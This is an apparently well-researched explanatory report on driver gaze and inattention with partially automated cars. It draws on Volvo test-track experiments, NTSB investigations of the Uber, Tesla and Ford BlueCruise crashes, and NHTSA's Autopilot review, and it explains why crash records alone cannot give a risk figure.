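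Looking at the road too little and looking at it too much can both be warning signs, mostly in different drivers. Some drivers keep looking at something else, while others hardly look anywhere but ahead. An ordinary driver spends about a fifth of the time looking at mirrors, instruments and the surroundings, so someone who stares forward for minutes on end may be daydreaming. A group average would hide both habits because they pull it in opposite directions.

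The other reason is that the rules use windows of different lengths, so one driver can break both. Take a driver who stares straight ahead for four of the last six minutes. In the other two minutes, the driver looks away five times, for 5 seconds each. The long stare breaks the concentration rule. Each 5-second look also produces about 3.4 seconds in which the 4-second window is mostly off-road, so the five looks add up to 17 seconds, or 4.7% of the six minutes, which breaks the attention rule. The driver's PRC over the six minutes could still be 93%. (Both rules must also hold over the last 30 minutes, so the driver would have to keep this up.)

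There is little evidence linking concentrated gaze to crashing, since the rule identified only 5 of the 21 drivers who crashed. Louw et al. (2016) found no reliable difference in crashes between the groups in the Leeds simulator's fog experiment, so that study does not strengthen the link.

The larger problem is that the published results don't include a test on new drivers. The combined rule has at least nine adjustable numbers, such as the 30%, the 4 seconds and the 0.9 seconds, and only 21 crashes to fit. Such a rule can match the quirks of one group of drivers, and it would almost certainly do worse with another group, or with a different car, road or reminder.

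Even if the rates held up, most alarms would be false wherever crashes are rarer than on the track. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drivers would fail to respond to such a hazard. The rule would catch 9 or 10 of them and also flag about 120 of the other 990. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the car's response to them is mild. The patent application proposes making the car wander a little more within its lane, so that it seems less capable and the driver expects less of it, but reports no trial of the idea.

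### The same hazard after a takeover request

Drivers could easily avoid the hazard if they knew that avoiding it was their job. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, staged the same swerve in front of the same kind of balloon car for 48 other Volvo employees, again after 30 minutes of driving, and none of them crashed.

Fifteen participants drove with adaptive cruise control and steered themselves. The other 33 rode in an XC90 that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. They could use a phone or a tablet, but had to take over when the car alerted them. The alert came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the object, so even the later alert came about 6 seconds before the lead car swerved.

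| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Time from request to switching off automation | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Noticed the object before the lead car swerved | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Started steering, before reaching the object | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most drivers who got a request were looking away from the road when it came. They then looked at the instrument cluster, as Pipkorn and colleagues also saw on public roads in Gothenburg. In the late group, some drivers only settled their gaze on the road as the lead car was swerving, or just after. They began to steer an average of 0.75 seconds after the swerve started, compared with 0.47 seconds for the cruise-control drivers. Gaze probably accounts for part of the extra delay, during which they travelled about 5 metres.

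The early request was safer, though takeover times do not show it. Drivers took about as long to get ready whether they had 9 seconds or 18, so those with 18 had time left over. More of them also noticed the object during the early glimpse and slowed down. But three drivers in this group took 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two fumbled the buttons, and the third had her feet up on the seat and was holding a phone and a notebook. The researchers think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with only 9 seconds. That no one in the late group crashed is therefore partly due to which drivers were assigned to it.

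Drivers in all three groups that avoided crashing were at least steering by hand when the object appeared. The request may have helped by making clear that drivers had control, but the cruise-control drivers did not crash either, and they got no request or warning. Someone who is holding the car in its lane has no reason to expect it to swerve around a balloon on its own. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest the same explanation, which also fits the crashes under Level 2, where the car had been steering perfectly for half an hour.

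Eight of the 30 Level 2 drivers who met the balloon car crashed, compared with none of the 15 using cruise control. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 100. The comparison is further limited because the researchers ran the two experiments separately, with different instructions, and did not assign people at random between Level 2 and the other modes. The later experiment also did not include a garbage bag.

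In another test-track experiment, reported in *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 employees played a tablet game while the car drove, then took over and steered through a set of roadwork cones. Nobody crashed in this experiment either, and drivers began steering at least as early as in manual driving. These results are less informative because every participant had already driven through the cones twice by hand and knew what was coming.

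In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis that draws on these experiments, Pipkorn (2022) concludes that engineers should design the two kinds of automation separately, because what is unsafe in one may be safe in the other. For example, drivers who had been reading a magazine avoided the balloon car after a timely request, while others who had been watching the road hit it.

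### Employees, back-seat passengers and balloons

All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, although the researchers excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on driving automation. As in Gothenburg, the participants may have trusted a Volvo more than customers would and known more about driver assistance. Greater trust would raise the crash rate if it delays drivers' responses, while greater knowledge would lower it.

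The staging may matter more, since the track was empty, a safety driver and a test leader rode in the back, and the object was a balloon or a bag. Some of the drivers who hit the bag in Experiment 2 said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five had decided not to intervene. On a real road, too, a driver might reasonably run over a garbage bag instead of swerving, and bags accounted for 13 of the 21 crashes.

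The later experiment answers part of this objection. Its participants also had two people in the back seat, an empty track and a balloon car, and all 48 steered around the balloon car. So the setting alone did not make people indifferent to hitting things. It could still have made Level 2 drivers more passive, since people who doubt whether to act have less reason to hurry with a professional sitting behind them. A test-track experiment can't separate that effect from trust in the car.

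Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often such crashes would happen in everyday driving. The 28% is the share of people who crashed in one deliberately difficult test, where the object came into full view about 2.5 seconds before impact and the car gave no warning, so it can't be converted into a crash rate per mile.

Owners have months to learn to trust a system, so they could be more certain than these drivers that the car will cope. But the test car in Experiments 1 and 3 drove roughly 20 miles without a visible mistake, while the hands-free cars that AAA tested in Los Angeles traffic had a notable event every 7.2 miles. Errors that frequent regularly remind drivers to expect errors, and drivers get fewer of these reminders from a better system.

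## Crashes on public roads

After a crash on a public road, investigators have to use the car's records, the driver's phone and witnesses to reconstruct when the hazard appeared and where the driver was looking. In test-track studies, researchers choose when the hazard appears and film every driver's eyes. Most of the evidence on public-road crashes comes from two US federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studies a small number of crashes in depth to find their causes, while NHTSA looks for safety defects and reviews hundreds of crashes.

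### An Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90, along a mapped route. A paid operator sat behind the wheel and had to watch the road and step in during emergencies. She had the same role as a Level 2 driver but stricter rules, since Uber told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

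A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. As the car approached the pedestrian, she looked for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked back at the road about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The software then reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for 1 second in case of a false alarm. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which gave the operator effectively no warning of the failure.

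The sensors tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds, which may differ from how long a person could have seen her. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and simple arithmetic supports this. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 21 metres. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to start braking would travel another 30 metres first. To stop in time, the operator would therefore have had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact. The operator looked up when the car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian.

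The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, so the main protection was the operator watching the road.

### Inferring gaze from a missing response

Few customers' cars had a camera on the driver's eyes in those years, so investigators relied on indirect evidence. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. NHTSA estimated from a reconstruction that the lorry should have been visible for at least 7 seconds before the crash, but nobody recorded where the driver was looking. The NTSB notes that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot, but Shutko and colleagues found that hands on the wheel are a poor indicator of where a driver is looking.

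The evidence is better for the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a 2017 Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier and its driver died. The NTSB found that he had been playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on, and describes this as a clear example of intentional misuse. He must have looked away from the road some of the time to play, but he may have looked up every few seconds, so the game alone does not show how long his last glance away was.

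In its other investigations of Level 2 crashes before the Ford cases, NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged from their failure to respond to an obvious hazard. Seven seconds without braking strongly suggests that the driver was not watching, but a driver who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act, as some did on Volvo's test track, would leave the same record as one who was reading a message.

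### San Antonio: a camera that judged the driver attentive

The two BlueCruise crashes in 2024 are more informative because the cars had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode. The system recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the 5 seconds before impact.

On the evening of 24 February, one of them hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. NTSB lists these glances:

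| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s |

Percent road center (PRC) over the 5 seconds was 20%. Elsewhere, the NTSB gives the total time the driver looked at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to 1 second, so 0.4 seconds is probably the length of the longest single glance.

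No glance at the screen lasted 2 seconds, so a count of long glances would have been zero. But the driver looked away from the road for 4 seconds in total, well above the 2 seconds at which risk doubled in manual driving. Ford's system rated the driver as attentive throughout. It gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for 5 unbroken seconds, and a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, requires a 2-second look at the road before its count of repeated short glances may restart.

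The car had also warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for 5 to 8 seconds. NTSB adds these periods to the final 4 seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But most of the first period came before the last 30 seconds, so the records show him looking away for only about 10 to 13 of them. The true figure could be higher because the car did not save gaze data for the time between these periods.

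The driver's account conflicts with these data. He told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", though he acknowledged that he might have glanced at the navigation screen. A still image from 2 seconds before impact shows one eye closed and the other partly open, but this may have been a blink, and NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

NTSB measured about 1,300 feet (396 metres) of straight road before the Honda and divided by the Ford's speed to calculate that the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The road had lighting, traffic was sparse, and a driver ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

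A driver who can see a car 12 seconds away can't necessarily tell that it has stopped. Under the looming formula that Morando and colleagues used, someone looking straight ahead would first notice the Honda's image growing from about 129 metres away, 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from that speed takes about 113 metres with hard braking and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. An attentive driver could still have stopped or steered away, but would have had much less than 12 seconds to react. The Honda's hazard lights were probably on, which would have helped.

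All three of the driver's looks at the road fell within those last 3.9 seconds, and they were too short. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people could spot an obvious hazard in under half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% did, people given brief views missed the hazard in 57% of trials. The second condition is much closer to driving on an empty highway at night, where hazards are rare.

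### Philadelphia: a camera that mistook a phone for the road

On 3 March another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph (116 km/h) on a highway in Philadelphia, and two men died. The camera system logged the driver's gaze as on the road throughout the last 5 seconds, with high confidence, so PRC was 100%.

This figure is doubtful. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows the driver facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb around it. Investigators seated another person in the same posture in a similar Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. Each time he did, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column, so it can't see a phone held above the wheel, and a phone in that position is almost in line with the driver's view of the road.

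NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone, but investigators never got access to it, and phone records show no call or text at the time. NTSB also estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, so she could have been looking at the road and responded too late or not at all. The gaze data are compatible with either phone use or impairment by alcohol.

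It is also uncertain how long the driver had to respond. Given the road's curve and crest, the sight line was at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed and 7.9 seconds at the posted limit of 45 mph. Another car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have hidden them for part of that time. That car was in the next lane 2 seconds before impact, according to the Ford's sensors, so the driver probably had a clear view for between 2 and 5 seconds.

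### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after Tesla recalled all cars with the system in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because data were missing, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. According to the category counts, the 489 also include 75 crashes with Full Self-Driving Beta. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

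NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines 143 of these frontal crashes, from 2018 to August 2022, in more detail. Investigators used video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders and logs to measure when the hazard would have come into an attentive driver's view. They had enough data for 109 crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
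| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view for at least 5 seconds. The share for all 143 crashes could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on how many of the other 34 had a hazard visible for that long. NHTSA says an attentive driver had time to avoid or lessen the impact in all 211 frontal crashes, but it timed the hazard in only about half of them.

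NHTSA also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which at the time relied on steering torque.

None of these figures measures gaze. A driver who could have seen a hazard for 8 seconds may or may not have looked at it. Many of the drivers who crashed were probably looking elsewhere, given how often Autopilot users looked down or at the screen in everyday driving. Others may have seen the hazard and expected the car to brake, as many drivers did on Volvo's track.

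### Full Self-Driving and sleeping drivers

NHTSA has since turned to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, and Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and concerns a series of crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA escalated it in March 2026 over concerns that the system may not detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it. Both are mainly about the car's behaviour, but the second is also relevant to gaze, because a driver who gets no warning needs to be watching the road already.

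In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about drivers' attention. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that California drivers had received 13 citations and that Krishnamoorthi asked for answers by 30 September. Owners get around the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy.

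The videos are good evidence that the camera does not detect every sleeping driver. They can't show how common sleeping is, because they include only people whom somebody filmed and posted online, and many millions of hours of driving with the system on went unfilmed.

### Why crashes alone give no risk figure

Crash files lack a record of the drivers who looked away and did not crash. Suppose investigators had perfect gaze data for 100 Level 2 crashes and found that 60 of the drivers were looking away. That would sound like proof that looking away is dangerous, but it depends on how often drivers look away when nothing happens. The numbers in this table are invented:

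| Invented numbers | Looking away | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crashes | 60 | 40 |
| 100 random moments of ordinary driving | 20 | 80 |

The odds ratio is (60 × 80) / (40 × 20), or 6, so looking away would be strongly linked to crashing. If the second row were 60 and 40, the odds ratio would be 1, and there would be no link. If it were 75 and 25, the odds ratio would be 0.5, and looking away would seem protective. Crash investigations supply only the first row, so they can't distinguish between these three cases. The 100-Car study could fill in both rows because its cameras also recorded the same drivers' ordinary trips.

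NHTSA's crash counts cannot be compared with gaze data from the month-long study of borrowed Teslas to estimate how much looking away raises the risk of a crash. In that study, drivers were looking away from the road, mirrors and windows 23% of the time just before a hands-on-wheel reminder. Setting that against NHTSA's 59 of 109 crashes gives an odds ratio of about 4, but the ratio is meaningless because the 59 are crashes with a hazard in view for 5 seconds or more, not crashes in which the driver was looking away. The 23% also comes from 14 new users on different roads. A proper comparison would measure gaze the same way in crashes and in driving without a crash, and match the moments on road, time of day and system. It could also include occasions when the car missed a hazard and the driver stepped in, which would show whether drivers' gaze differed between those occasions and the crashes.

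The first row is also limited because investigators see only some of the crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when airbags or similar devices deploy, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment. Ford's data did not include airbag deployment. The company learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB a month later.

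Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of the total from all carmakers, while Ford reported 35. NTSB attributes much of this difference to how the companies find out about crashes, so the counts don't show which system is riskier.

Investigators also choose cases for reasons connected with the driver's attention. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began with Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside or in the road. These vehicles are usually easy to see from a distance, so a sample that starts with such crashes will contain many that an attentive driver could have avoided. Where investigators infer inattention from a driver's failure to respond, those cases cannot be evidence that the two are linked.

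Comparing crash rates across groups of cars avoids some of these problems. NTSB describes an IIHS analysis of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The cars with Level 2 automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The analysis is useful evidence about the automation, but it has no gaze data, so it can't show whether the drivers who looked away were the ones who crashed.

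### Reading inattention into every crash

A driver who crashes with automation on was not necessarily looking away. In NHTSA's files, the other driver was at fault in 165 of the 956 crashes, and the Tesla lost grip in 145, for example on a wet road. A driver watching the road closely could have been in any of these.

In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden the system. NHTSA is also investigating the crash. If the driver was controlling the car, the crash is not an example of someone failing to supervise automation, even if people first assumed it was.

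An override does not prove that the driver was paying attention. In 111 of the crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. NHTSA thinks that disengaged drivers, combined with the design of the system, were the main cause. Investigators need the steering and pedal records from the last few seconds to tell a deliberate override from an accidental one, and a recording of the driver's eyes to know whether the driver had seen the danger.
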